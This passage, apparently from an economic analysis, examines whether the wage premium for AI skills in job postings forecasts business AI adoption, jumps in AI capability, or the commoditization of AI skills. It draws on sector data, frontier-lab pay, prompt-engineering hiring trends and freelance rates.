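In Britain, the premium and adoption rose over the same period, though the dates of the figures can make it look as if the premium rose first. PwC's premium for the United Kingdom tripled to 34 percent in 2025, and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) found that adoption had doubled. The department interviewed 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026, about a year after it commissioned the first round, so adoption was rising during the same months in which PwC collected the 2025 salaries. Most of the increase in the premium probably came from a change in the mix of AI jobs.

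Following individual firms would be a much better test. Kharazian's data contain the month in which each firm first paid for AI. A researcher could match these firms to their job postings and check whether they began offering higher pay for AI skills before or after that month, compared with similar firms that hadn't yet adopted AI. The release of ChatGPT would affect both groups, so its effect would no longer make the premium appear to rise before adoption.

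### Comparing sectors

Without enough years of data, a forecaster can still check whether the premium is higher in sectors that use AI more. Four sectors in PwC's 2025 data seem to fit this pattern. The premium and the posting share both fall from technology, media and telecoms to professional services, then financial services, then health. The table adds the other four sectors, PwC's American premiums and, where a Census Bureau category roughly matches, the share of American businesses that use AI.

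| Sector | Premium, worldwide | Posting share, worldwide | Premium, US | US businesses using AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer markets | 118% | Below 5.4% | 150% | About 14% (retail, May) |
| Technology, media and telecoms | 84% | 11.4% | 65% | 39.7% (information, May) |
| Energy, utilities and resources | 75% | Below 5.4% | 87% | – |
| Manufacturing | 73% | Below 5.4% | 78% | – |
| Professional services | 67% | 5.6% | 55% | – |
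| Financial services | 53% | 5.4% | 54% | 33.9% (May) |
| Health | 37% | 0.9% | 39% | 27.6% (September–October) |
| Government and public sector | 16% | Below 5.4% | 24% | – |

The May adoption figures come from Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. PwC gives exact posting shares for only four sectors, but it also names the three highest, so the others must be below 5.4 percent.

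A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and near 0 if they are unrelated. The formula is 1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of sectors and D is the sum of the squared differences between each sector's two ranks. For the four sectors with exact shares, D is 0 and the correlation is 1, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

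The pattern weakens or disappears when consumer markets is added, because that sector has the highest premium of the five but ranks fourth at best in posting share. The rank correlation drops to 0.4 if it ranks fourth (the squared rank differences sum to 12) and to 0 if it ranks fifth (they sum to 20).

With all eight sectors, the correlation depends on the order of the five lowest posting shares. The most favorable order gives a D of 36 and a correlation of 0.57, and the least favorable gives a D of 108 and a correlation of −0.29. Even the higher correlation is below the roughly 0.74 needed to pass the usual test of statistical significance with eight sectors.

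Comparing the premium with adoption itself gives no basis for a forecast, because the sign of the correlation depends on how adoption is measured. Across the four American sectors with Census Bureau figures, the rank correlation is −0.2, because retail has by far the highest premium and the lowest adoption. But Ramp's payment records show higher adoption in retail than in health care, and using that order changes the correlation to 0.4.

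PwC explains the premium in the American consumer sector as a large reward for scarce AI skills in specialized jobs, but its raw premiums could also reflect ordinary pay differences between jobs. Suppose a supermarket chain and a bank each offer a data scientist $130,000. If the supermarket's other job advertisements offer $52,000 on average and the bank's offer $84,000, the supermarket's premium is 150 percent and the bank's is 55 percent. Those are close to PwC's American figures for the two sectors, although both employers pay the same for the skill.

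The sector ranking may therefore reflect the low pay of most shop staff more than it reflects AI. A fair test would estimate the premium within detailed occupations in each sector, as Koll and colleagues do for the whole economy, and compare it with adoption a year later.

### When a high premium slows adoption

A high premium could also signal that adoption is about to slow, because it makes AI projects more expensive. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a firm has to pay for both software and staff. Suppose a manufacturer could save $310,000 a year with a system that needs $100,000 of software and a $200,000 engineer, for a net gain of $10,000 a year. If engineers' pay rises by 6 percent, to $212,000, the project loses $2,000 a year and the manufacturer should cancel it. Demand from many such firms may have pushed up the premium, which then discourages some of them from adopting AI.

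In OECD research, 40 percent of employers in manufacturing and finance said a lack of skills was the main barrier to adopting AI.

However, employers may not be short of the skills that earn the premium. If fewer than 1 percent of workers need advanced AI skills and about 1 percent have them, there is no obvious shortage, though the workers who have them may not be where they are needed. Many employers who cite a lack of skills may mean that their existing staff don't know how to use AI well. They could fix that with training, and the need would never appear in a job advertisement. The small businesses in the OECD survey also blamed maintenance costs and lack of time.

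Firm size provides some better evidence. The premium rose most at small and medium-sized firms after 2022. If a rising premium came before adoption, these firms should have been the next to adopt. Instead, AI use didn't change significantly among American firms with fewer than 20 employees between December 2025 and May 2026, while it increased among larger firms. By early October, Willison's six-survey average of AI use was 40.7 percent for firms with at least 250 employees and between 21 and 24 percent for every size group below 50 employees.

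This fits the idea that expensive specialists slow AI adoption at small firms, but doesn't prove it. Small firms also have less money and data, and the rise in their measured premium may not reflect higher pay for the same work. Castaneda and colleagues also define small firms differently from the Census Bureau. Still, the comparison shows that the largest increase in the premium was not a reliable sign of where adoption would rise next.

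Strong demand would make the coefficient d positive and a shortage would make it negative, so a forecaster doesn't know in advance which sign to expect. If both effects were real, d could be close to zero even though pay and adoption were closely connected. Separating the effects would require a cause of higher pay that was unrelated to firms' plans for AI, such as a cut in visas for engineers.

### Premium or posting share?

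The share of job postings that ask for AI skills is a better guide to adoption than the wage premium, though not a very good one. It ranks firm sizes in roughly the right order, since S&P 500 companies have the highest share and large firms have the highest adoption. Technology and finance are near the top of the sector rankings for both, while health care is the obvious exception. A rise in the share is also easier to interpret than a rise in pay, because more employers asking for AI skills is unlikely to mean that fewer will use AI.

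The posting share is also much easier to measure than the premium. If the ten million postings used by Castaneda and colleagues are spread evenly over the eight years, each quarter has about 300,000. Random sampling error in the quarterly posting share is then only about 0.02 or 0.03 percentage points, compared with a rise of more than 2 points since 2022. The premium can be estimated only from postings that state pay, and its quarterly error of roughly 1 to 2 log points is large compared with a total rise of about 8. Changes in which employers publish pay also don't affect the posting share.

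Neither the premium nor the posting share clearly rises before adoption. The evidence suggests that the large group of firms that buy finished tools adopt AI first and hire for AI skills later, if at all. The premium could still rise first among firms that build their own systems, which are few but account for much of the spending. The Census Bureau's latest reading and firms' stated plans are the natural starting point for forecasting how many businesses will use AI next year. The posting share might justify a small adjustment in sectors where firms employ many AI builders. The premium shouldn't change the forecast unless a firm-level test shows that it improves on forecasts made with those three indicators.

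## Does the premium anticipate jumps in what AI can do?

Under the capability hypothesis, labs that foresee an advance raise their pay offers to AI builders before the public learns of it. This would help forecasters only if they could see the higher offers before the release. But a lab with a breakthrough model may need chips more than people, and it may avoid a hiring spree that would alert its rivals.

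### An event study of a model release

An event study follows an outcome before and after a dated event and compares it with the same outcome in a group that the event should affect less. Here the event is the release of a model and the outcome is the pay that employers offer for AI-builder skills. A researcher could estimate:

ln w = baselines + b·AI + Σ β(k)·AI·M(k) + error

- w is the pay in a job posting.
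- The baselines capture the usual pay for the employer, occupation and county, and for all postings in that month.
- AI is 1 if the posting asks for an AI-builder skill and 0 otherwise.
- b is the premium in a starting period, before anyone could have known about the model.
- M(k) is 1 if the posting appeared k months after the release and 0 otherwise. Before the release, k is negative.
- β(k) is the change in the premium since the starting period.

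Economists call the β(k) for months before the event "leads" and those for later months "lags." Positive leads would suggest that labs bid up pay because of what they privately knew. If employers only react to a release, the leads should be zero and the lags positive.

The window could run from 18 months before the release to 12 months after it, with the first six months as the baseline. Using the month just before the release as the baseline, as many event studies do, would hide any anticipation because pay would already have risen by then. The comparison group should be software jobs that don't require AI skills, so that a boom or slump across the technology industry affects both groups.

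These invented figures show the change in the premium, in log points, under three explanations:

| Explanation | 18–13 months before | 12–7 months before | 6–1 months before | First 6 months after | Next 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs anticipate the release | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Employers react to the release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| The premium was already rising | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |

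The premium can rise before a release because employers anticipate the new model or because it was already rising, so an early rise alone doesn't show anticipation. If employers are anticipating the model, the premium should turn upward only after the lab has seen what the model can do, and it should rise at that lab before it rises at banks and hospitals. The researcher should also repeat the analysis for dates when nobody released an important model. If the premium seems to rise before those dates too, the rise before actual releases is weak evidence of anticipation.

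Overlapping releases are a practical problem. Labs now release major models every few months, so a 30-month window around one release contains many others.

### ChatGPT's release

The broad American premium doesn't appear to have risen in anticipation of ChatGPT. The adjusted series from Castaneda and colleagues fluctuated without a clear direction before November 2022 and began its sustained rise afterward, as it would if employers were reacting to the release. The premium also rose most at small and medium-sized firms. An accounting practice or a regional manufacturer couldn't see OpenAI's unreleased work, so those firms were probably responding to public information.

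OpenAI had finished training the model underlying ChatGPT in early 2022, and it was already selling software developers access to similar models. Labs that understood what these models could do had most of a year before ChatGPT's release to raise their wage offers. But this also means that the release was a jump in public attention more than in capability, so a premium that rose afterward lagged behind both.

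The series could have missed a small early rise. Before 2023, each quarterly estimate was uncertain by roughly 2 log points, so the change from one half-year to the next was also uncertain by about 2. A researcher could reliably detect only a rise of about 4 log points or more, which is half of the premium's increase since 2022. The data therefore rule out a large early rise across the job market but provide little evidence about a modest one, or one confined to a few labs.

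The premium's rise in 2023 came before later advances in AI, but a rise in any month would have done so, because AI systems have improved almost continuously since then. To count as a forecast, the premium would have to rise before unusually fast progress and stay flat before ordinary progress, which a premium that climbs steadily for three years can't do.

It is also uncertain how much of the rise ChatGPT caused. Castaneda and colleagues note that the rise coincided with wider changes in the labor market after the pandemic, including more digitalization and new ways of organizing work. Technology companies were also laying off staff, which can raise the premium without any increase in pay for AI work. Suppose an AI engineer's advertised pay stays at $150,000 while pay in comparable jobs falls from $120,000 to $114,000. The premium rises from 22 to 27 log points, an increase nearly as large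 as the difference Castaneda and colleagues found between the years before and after ChatGPT. The industry's slump could also have lowered the premium if companies cut their best-paid AI openings first, in which case part of the later rise was a recovery.

Several pay-transparency laws took effect around the time of ChatGPT's release. New York City began to require salaries in job advertisements on November 1, 2022, four weeks before the release, and California and Washington State followed on January 1, 2023. These places have many of the country's best-paid technology jobs. An event study of ChatGPT could keep newly visible salaries from distorting its results by using only states whose rules didn't change.

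### Pay for frontier researchers

The people most likely to know about a coming advance work at a handful of labs, and their pay has little to do with the ordinary market for AI skills. The median salary in LinkedIn data was $177,000 for AI jobs, $80,000 for other jobs and $236,000 for heads of AI (Royle, 2026, *Millennials are winning the AI talent wars*). At Anthropic, the average employee cost the company $106,920 a month in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.28 million a year (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*).

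The largest documented offer came from Meta in 2025. It was worth up to $1.5 billion to the researcher Andrew Tulloch if he earned the maximum bonus and Meta's shares did exceptionally well, according to a Chinese article relaying The Wall Street Journal's reporting (凤凰网, 2026, *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta*). Tulloch refused it, joined Meta a few months later on undisclosed terms and announced his departure in September 2026. For comparison, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, earned $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*). At its maximum, Meta's offer was 83 times as large, though it would presumably have paid out over several years.

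Job advertisements barely cover this market. Nobody advertised the Tulloch package, and the salaries labs advertise leave out most of the pay. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026) reports that stock awards made up $1.1 billion of Anthropic's $1.7 billion in personnel costs for the quarter, so an advertisement could have shown at most 35 percent of what the average employee cost.

The labs are also too small to affect the average premium much. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, five times as many as at the end of 2024, so it added about 2,400 a year, or 0.7 percent of the American builder jobs that CSET counted in 2025. If Anthropic had advertised all 2,400 jobs and then doubled their pay, the average builder premium would have risen by only about 0.5 log points.

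### What the large offers reflect

Meta's offers are weak evidence of private knowledge because Meta was behind other companies. According to 凤凰网, Mark Zuckerberg was spending heavily on researchers in the summer of 2025 to catch up. Meta may still have been buying knowledge, since Tulloch had worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. But a recruit mostly brings knowledge of methods a rival already has.

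A forecaster who took Meta's 2025 job offers as a sign that it would soon have better models would have been right. By September 2026 the company had released competitive models and Muse, a personal AI agent. But that forecast is only about Meta's position relative to other companies, and Meta can catch up with them without any improvement in the best AI systems.

Because outside offers raise pay, competition between companies could explain the size of the offers even if nobody has learned anything new about future AI systems. If a researcher is worth $300 million to one company and $60 million to the next, the first has to pay only a little over $60 million. If another company that values the researcher at $250 million joins the bidding, the price rises to a little over $250 million. Researchers do have several bidders. Two of Tulloch's co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, left OpenAI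 in August 2026, one for Google and the other for Meta.

The growth of computing budgets is another possible cause. A researcher who chooses better experiments makes better use of the chips that run them, so the researcher's value depends on how many chips there are:

v = g × C

- v is how much more the researcher is worth per year than the next-best candidate.
- g is the proportion by which the researcher makes the computing more productive.
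- C is the annual cost of the computing that the researcher directs.

If g is 5 percent, the researcher is worth an extra $5 million with a computing budget of $100 million, and an extra $50 million with a budget of $1 billion. Pay could rise tenfold because of investment the company has already announced.

Anthropic's finances make this plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the registration document for the company's share sale, puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, or about $150 million per employee. Using that computing 1 percent more efficiently would be worth $1.5 million per employee, more than the average employee costs in a year. This comparison overstates the benefit, because the commitments presumably run for many years and much of the computing will serve customers. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*,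 reports that the value of Anthropic's own use of its Claude models, at list prices, grew more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, and that in April it passed the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding stock. Anthropic doesn't pay itself list prices, so the real cost was probably much lower. If the models take over more of the research, the same growth could eventually reduce the value of a human researcher.

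Rivalry and computing budgets together seem enough to explain offers of this size. Private knowledge could still play a part, since a lab that expects an advance may buy more chips and compete harder for staff. But forecasters can see chip purchases directly, and labs spend far more on them than on salaries.

### Why company filings come too late

杨 reports that, according to Anthropic's filing, the company's personnel costs were more than twice its revenue in 2023 and 15 percent of it in the first nine months of 2026. Spending twice as much on staff as a company earns makes sense only if its managers and investors expect much better products, and in this case they were right. But many start-ups that later fail also spend more on staff than they earn, and the 2023 figure became public only in the fall of 2026, too late to help anyone forecast the advances in between.

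Average pay at Anthropic may have fallen while its models improved. Personnel costs were $4.8 billion over the first nine months of the year and $1.7 billion in the third quarter, so third-quarter costs were about 10 percent above the average of the first two quarters. If Anthropic's workforce grew at a steady rate, it was about 40 percent larger in the third quarter than in the first half of the year, and the cost per employee would have fallen by about a fifth. New sales staff or an unusual stock charge early in the year could explain this, but in either case the company-wide average would be a poor measure of demand for researchers.

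Employees' wealth is an even worse guide. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) values the shares underlying employees' options and stock units at about $43.9 million per employee at the offering price of $83 a share, before subtracting what employees must pay to exercise the options. Fore's *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (2026) reports that at least 400 early hires will be worth $100 million or more. Companies generally record a stock award at its value on the day they grant it, and Anthropic's recorded awards in the third quarter came to about $830,000 per employee at an annual rate. Most of the $43.9 million therefore probably comes from increases in the share price after Anthropic granted the awards, which a forecaster can track without any pay data.

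Paying in stock can also hide what insiders expect. Suppose a lab and a recruit both privately believe that a new model will double the share price. An award recorded at $1 million is then worth $2 million to both of them, so the lab can attract the recruit without raising its recorded offer, and might even offer less. Recorded pay would therefore not rise before the release, even though both sides expected the share price to double.

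Staff may also plan their moves around releases. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* that Tulloch delayed his departure until the company had launched its Muse models and assistant. If other researchers do the same, labs will make many of their largest offers just after a release, to keep people or replace them. An event study would then find positive lags caused more by the timing of resignations than by the model.

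### Breakthrough patents and later pay

The best evidence connecting the premium to technological advances comes from patents. Koll and colleagues scored American patents from 2010 to 2016 on how much their text differed from earlier patents and resembled those of the following five years. They classed the top tenth as breakthroughs. They then used software to link the patents' abstracts to skill descriptions with similar meanings, and checked whether job postings from 2020 to 2024 offered higher pay for new skills related to breakthroughs.

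Postings paid more when several of their new skills were linked to breakthrough patents. Those whose new skills had no such link paid about 4 to 6 percent more than similar postings without new skills, however many new skills they listed. The premium was about 8 percent with two linked skills and more than 12 percent with seven or more. Only 36.5 percent of the postings with a new skill had at least one linked to a breakthrough. The results cover new skills of all kinds and don't isolate AI.

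Koll and colleagues also used the patents as an instrumental variable, an outside influence that helps separate cause from correlation. The method divides the patents' effect on pay by their effect on the chance that a posting lists a new skill. Suppose postings with 50 more linked patents are 10 percentage points more likely to list a new skill and pay 2.2 log points more. The estimated premium for a new skill is then 2.2 / 0.10 = 22 log points, or about 25 percent. The actual estimates were 25 percent in the main comparison and 11 percent in the strictest one, compared with about 4 and 2 percent from ordinary regressions. Giving more weight to frequently cited patents raised both instrumental-variable estimates above 60 percent.

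The method works only if the patents affect pay solely through new skills, which is doubtful. The skills listed in the average posting, old and new, link it to 45 breakthrough patents. If an established skill such as programming has many linked patents and also pays well, the method attributes some of programming's pay to the new skill. Koll and colleagues instead explain the 60 percent estimate by saying that the method gives more weight to the most valuable new skills and corrects for errors in identifying them. That may account for part of the difference, but 60 percent is about five times the premium they found for postings with seven or more linked skills, so it is hard to accept as the premium for a single new skill.

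Even if the estimates were right, they would show only that past inventions raise later pay. The patents date from 2010 to 2016 and the salaries from 2020 to 2024, a gap of 4 to 14 years. No one could have identified the breakthroughs at the time, because whether a patent counts as one depends on patents from the next five years. A 2016 patent, for example, doesn't get its final score until 2021.

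To show that pay predicts invention, a researcher would have to check whether the skills with the highest premiums in 2020 to 2024 had more breakthrough patents later, after allowing for how many they had before. Some connection is likely, because high pay draws people into a field and some of them will invent things. But that process takes years and would reveal little about when the next advance will come. The test would also miss advances that labs keep secret instead of patenting.

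### Where early information might appear

The premium in job advertisements is not a good reason to expect a jump in capability. If any pay data give early signs of one, they are probably the offers that frontier labs make to researchers in particular specialties. Suppose a lab raises its offers to experts in one training method from $900,000 to $1.4 million, while its offers to other researchers stay at $900,000. A bigger computing budget or a higher share price would tend to raise both sets of offers, so the gap suggests that the lab has learned something about the method. The evidence would be stronger if the gap opened before published results made the method fashionable.

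Testing this requires dated job offers that separate cash from stock, value the stock on the day of the offer, and identify the employer and the specialty. Labs and recruiters have such records, and companies that sell pay data, such as Pave, may have some of them. The US Department of Labor publishes the employer, job title and salary from visa applications, but these records leave out stock and seldom reveal a specialty. The test also requires knowing when each lab finished training its models, because private knowledge of what they can do begins then.

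A single case of pay rising before a jump in capability could easily be chance. If pay in a specialty rises faster than other researchers' pay half the time by chance, it will do so before five jumps in a row about 3 percent of the time. The researcher should therefore have at least five jumps, chosen in advance by a rule such as progress well above the recent trend, and should also count the times when pay rose and no jump followed.

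## Does a falling premium show that AI skills have become ordinary?

The premium for an AI skill can fall because the skill has become ordinary, as the commoditization hypothesis holds, or because companies have lost interest in it. The premium can also hold steady while a skill disappears from the market.

### Four ways to lose a premium

Suppose a marketing analyst earns 5 percent more than her colleagues because she can build machine learning models of customer behavior. Her premium could disappear for any of four reasons:

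- More people learn the skill, until employers can find it without paying extra.
- Tools improve. A new product builds the model from a request in plain English, so any analyst can do it.
- Employers take the skill for granted. They still need it but stop mentioning it in advertisements, as they did with email.
- Demand collapses, because companies find that the models don't raise sales.

Each cause should leave a different pattern in the data. "Qualified workers" here means people who have learned the skill.

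| Cause | Premium | Posting share | Qualified workers | Use of AI for the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people learn the skill | Falls | Rises or holds steady | Increase quickly | Rises |
| Tools remove the need for it | Falls | Falls | Stop increasing, since training no longer pays | Rises |
| Employers take it for granted | Usually falls in the data | Falls | Numerous and stable | High and stable |
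| Demand collapses | Falls, unless workers leave just as fast | Falls | Decrease | Falls |

Forecasters can't tell the last three causes apart using only data on pay and job postings. They also need to know how many people have the skill and whether companies still use AI for the work.

The number of people learning about AI is growing fast. Coursera's *Job Skills Report* (2026) says that generative AI enrollments among its business customers' employees grew 234 percent in a year. Manufacturing workers may be learning AI skills faster than their employers are seeking them. Human Resources Director's *Despite worker upskilling, few employers hiring for AI skills* reports, using data from the course provider Udemy and the job site Indeed, that about 60 percent of manufacturing employees' learning concerns AI, while manufacturers still mostly advertise for traditional skills such as quality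 control. Enrollments overstate the supply of AI skills because many people who start a course never become good at the subject.

If employers take a skill for granted, they may stop mentioning it in job advertisements, and the measured premium can fall without any change in pay. Suppose 40 of every 100 analyst jobs require an AI tool and pay $84,000, and the other 60 pay $80,000. If all 40 advertisements mention the tool, the premium is 5 percent. If half stop mentioning it, those 20 jobs join the comparison group, whose average rises to $81,000, and the premium falls to 3.7 percent. The premium could also rise if the employers that still mention the tool have the most specialized and best-paid jobs.

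Pay for AI skills can fall because demand for them weakens, even if the skills have not become ordinary. Indeed Hiring Lab found that the share of American postings mentioning AI peaked in early 2022, then declined as companies hired fewer people for machine learning and modeling jobs. The share began to recover in mid-2023, when employers started asking for generative AI skills. Average pay in British AI postings slipped over roughly the same period. Technology companies were cutting back, so a forecaster would have been wrong to conclude from the lower pay that machine learning had become ordinary.

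### Adobe Flash

Demand for a skill can also collapse without any fall in pay, as it did for Adobe Flash after Apple's announcement in 2010. MIT IDE's *The Case for Technological Reskilling* (2020) reports that Horton and Tambe also detected no fall in the number of applicants per job. Flash specialists learned other skills, mostly on the job, and newcomers became less likely to specialize in Flash, so supply quickly fell with demand. If 1,000 jobs with 10,000 applications become 400 jobs with 4,000 applications, each job still gets ten applications, and employers have little reason to offer less.

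This is unusual, because earlier research on mass layoffs and plant closings, which MIT IDE cites for comparison, found that displaced workers lost 15 percent or more of their earnings. Flash developers did better because they were already used to replacing their skills and paid attention to what a project would teach them. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, Tambe gives the example of a risky start-up that asks engineers to work with technology they can't use elsewhere. The start-up has to offer them either a stable career or skills that other companies want, and it can't offer stability.

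Employers who still need a declining skill may have to pay more for it, because workers avoid such skills. Programmers who know COBOL, a language from the mainframe era, have earned relatively high wages for years. Horton and Tambe found in *The Death of a Technical Skill* that older workers are less averse to declining skills, because they have fewer years left to benefit from learning a new one.

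Flash developers could move more easily than many workers could, because they were freelancers in a market where people change projects often. A salaried engineer at a bank would probably take longer. But many AI skills, like Flash skills, depend on a single company's product. If an AI lab withdrew a popular tool for building agents, the number of advertisements mentioning it could fall by 90 percent in a year while the pay offered in the remaining ones stayed the same. The skill's decline would then show up in the number of advertisements but not in the premium.

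### Prompt engineering from 2023 to 2026

Prompt engineering, or writing instructions that get good results from a language model, is the best-known case of an AI skill that seemed to become ordinary. Fore (2025), in *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing*, recalls that people talked of it in 2023 as a career paying $200,000 with no coding required. The trade blog Salesforce Ben reports offers as high as $375,000. Searches for prompt engineering jobs on Indeed peaked in April 2023, only five months after ChatGPT's release.

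Few employers ever created jobs for prompt engineers. For *Prompt Engineer*, Vu and Oppenlaender (2025) collected 20,662 LinkedIn advertisements from 60 countries on a single day in April 2025. The advertisements were for prompt engineers and four established roles: data analysts, data scientists, data engineers and machine learning engineers. Only 72, or 0.35 percent, were for prompt engineers. Vu and Oppenlaender think this was probably close to the peak, because people still wrote most prompts by hand and AI agents have since taken over some of that work. In a survey of 31,000 workers commissioned by Microsoft, prompt engineer ranked second to last among the new roles that companies were considering adding.

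Yet advertisements for other jobs mentioned the skill more and more often. KDnuggets' *The AI Skills That Actually Show Up in Job Postings Right Now* describes an analysis of more than 360,000 postings from late 2025 to mid-2026, in which 7 percent listed prompt engineering and 6 percent listed ChatGPT. The sample probably contains many technical jobs, since about a fifth of the postings listed an AI skill, compared with Lightcast's figure of 2.5 percent for the whole American market in 2025. The evidence for growth is clearer than the evidence for the level, since KDnuggets also cites the technology job site Dice, which found that demand for prompt engineering had grown 253 percent in a year.

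The job title therefore disappeared for different reasons than the skill would. Crouse (2025) writes in *Forget Prompt Engineering* that companies chose to train employees across all kinds of jobs, partly because generative AI is easy to prompt. Malcolm Frank, chief executive of TalentGenius, makes a similar point in OODA Loop's *AI is already eating its own* and adds that AI can now help people write prompts. More people had learned the skill and using the tools required less of it, but many employers still listed it as late as mid-2026.

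Employers may be starting to ask for basic AI skills less often. Walla's *כולם למדו לכתוב פרומפטים. עכשיו המעסיקים כבר רוצים משהו אחר* (2026), an Israeli news article, reports that the HR software company Workday found a 25 percent drop within months in advertised demand for basic AI skills, while demand for people who can really work with AI jumped. This seems to conflict with LinkedIn's finding, reported by the trade publication CIO Dive, that postings requiring AI literacy grew by more than 70 percent in a year. Both could be right, because if the number of postings rose from 100 to 227 and then fell by a quarter, it would still be 70 percent above where it started. The two findings also come from different companies' data, so a forecaster should wait for another source before treating the drop as a turning point.

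The evidence on pay is much worse. The famous salaries were the top offers in a few advertisements, often for harder work than writing prompts. Vu and Oppenlaender cite a "Senior Prompt Engineer" job that the AI Safety Institute advertised in July 2024 for £65,000 to £135,000. The work included drawing out the capabilities of advanced AI systems and improving the software that lets them act as agents. That is much closer to an AI-builder skill than to asking a chatbot to improve a memo. Such advertisements became rare, but that doesn't show that pay for writing prompts fell, because hardly anyone had been paying $375,000 for that.

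### Does basic AI literacy still earn more?

Freelance work offers a cleaner test, because clients often state an hourly rate. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares AI-related postings with other postings on Upwork, a large freelance platform. The researchers, who work for OpenAI and Upwork, counted a posting as AI-related if it called for AI skills, required AI tools or involved improving AI output.

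| Difference between AI-related and other postings | Raw | Same kind of work, same month |
|---|---|---|
| Posted hourly rate | 9% | 1.5% |
| Posted budget for fixed-price projects | 70% | 52% |
| Hours worked in the first 90 days after hiring | – | 41% |

Clients paid about 1.5 percent more per hour for AI-related work and bought about 41 percent more hours, so an AI-related hourly contract was worth about 43 percent more (1.015 × 1.41 = 1.43). That is not far from the 52 percent gap in project budgets. Most of the budget gap therefore probably comes from bigger projects, and someone who saw only the budgets could overestimate the premium for AI skills.

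The 1.5 percent premium on Upwork is close to the strictest American estimate for AI-user skills, about 1.4 log points. But the Upwork figure also covers people who build AI systems. Making chatbots and machine learning models was still the largest type of AI-related work in 2025, although its share had fallen from 21.8 to 17.8 percent in two years. If builders earn more per hour than users, the premium for using AI could be below 1.5 percent.

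That doesn't show that the premium has fallen. Chin and colleagues report one figure for the whole period, so the premium may have been small from the start. Upwork clients can also hire worldwide, so the supply of any skill is more elastic for them than for a hospital in Ohio that needs someone on site.

Employers may still prefer applicants with AI skills even if they pay them no more. *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* describes a hiring experiment in which recruiters chose office assistants who listed skills such as AI-powered scheduling or writing prompts over a rival roughly 55 to 60 percent of the time. A rate of 50 percent would mean no advantage. In most cases, recruiters gave self-reported skills nearly as much weight as certificates, although a certificate helped office assistants who lacked a degree.

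This kind of advantage would disappear once every applicant listed the skill, because a recruiter choosing between two people can't prefer both. Employers could then penalize applicants who left it out without paying a premium to those who included it. For now, familiarity with AI seems to strengthen the preference, since recruiters who used AI daily or weekly favored AI-skilled applicants more than recruiters who seldom used it did. If that is because they know what the skills are worth, the preference could grow as more recruiters use AI. Graphic design was an exception. Designers who merely claimed AI skills gained almost nothing, and 44 percent of the recruiters for those jobs viewed AI skills negatively.

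### Bonuses that don't appear in advertisements

Employers can also change what they pay for AI skills without changing an advertised salary. Human Resources Director's *AI skills carry a nearly $18,000 premium, but pay bands aren’t budging* (2026) describes figures that Lightcast and the staffing company Randstad presented in September 2026. In Randstad's survey, more than 63 percent of employees said their pay still depended strictly on their job title and its pay band, the fixed range of salaries for a role. Base salaries in American digital jobs were growing by only 2.5 to 3.8 percent a year, but employers were directing bonuses and performance pay to specialists in areas such as AI automation. Randstad reports that growth in base pay for AI specialists in Canada has "matured" and that employers there are also moving toward discretionary bonuses.

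An invented example shows how much the premium can change without affecting advertised salaries. An AI specialist's advertised salary is $132,000 and a similar engineer's is $120,000, so the advertised premium is 10 percent. Both normally receive a $5,000 bonus. If the company raises the specialist's bonus to $30,000, she earns $162,000 in total against the engineer's $125,000, and the true premium is about 30 percent. If AI skills become common two years later and the company cuts her bonus back to $5,000, the true premium falls to about 10 percent, but the advertised premium stays at 10 percent throughout.

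Employers like bonuses partly because they are easy to cut. If AI skills lost value, bonuses would therefore probably fall before salaries, and a premium calculated from advertised salaries would fall late. The total pay of a fixed group of workers would be a better guide.

Lightcast's presentation also repeated the 28 percent premium it first published in July 2025, so the figure doesn't show that the premium held up over the following year. Elizabeth Crofoot, Lightcast's principal economist, said that many employers add the term "artificial intelligence" to job advertisements to attract applicants. If more employers do this, the measured premium will fall because the label has become common, even if pay for the skill itself doesn't fall.

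### Lower barriers to entry

AI can also make a skill ordinary by helping less qualified people do the work. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, give the example of paralegals who use AI to produce documents that once required an attorney. The attorneys become more productive, which tends to raise their pay, but they also face more competitors. Hosseini and Lichtinger call this a race between productivity and scarcity. For a small change in one occupation, holding pay elsewhere constant, it comes to:

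change in log pay = [(σ − 1) × G − m × N / L] / (σ + ε)

- G is the share of working time that AI saves.
- N is the share of the whole workforce that becomes newly qualified for the occupation.
- m is the fraction of those people who would actually take the work.
- L is the occupation's current share of the workforce.
- ε is again the supply elasticity, here for a single occupation.
- σ is again the elasticity of substitution, here between the outputs of different occupations.

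Suppose machine learning engineers make up 1 percent of the workforce, AI saves 30 percent of their time, σ is 2 and ε is 1. If another 2 percent of the workforce becomes able to do the job and a tenth of them would take it, m × N / L is 0.20, and engineers' pay rises by (0.30 − 0.20) / 3, or about 3 log points. If another 6 percent becomes able to do it instead, m × N / L is 0.60, and pay changes by (0.30 − 0.60) / 3, a fall of 10 log points. Engineers are equally productive in both cases and employment in the occupation grows in both, but pay falls in the second because many more people can do the job.

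Hosseini and Lichtinger estimated the two forces by having a language model rate the expertise needed for 19,265 tasks in 923 occupations, with and without help from AI. Time savings were larger in occupations that need more expertise. The number of newly qualified workers also grew with expertise, but dropped sharply at the very top, where so few people are nearly qualified that even much lower requirements let in hardly anyone. In their model, pay therefore rises sharply in the most expert occupations, while workers in the upper middle of the expertise range lose much of their gain to new competitors.

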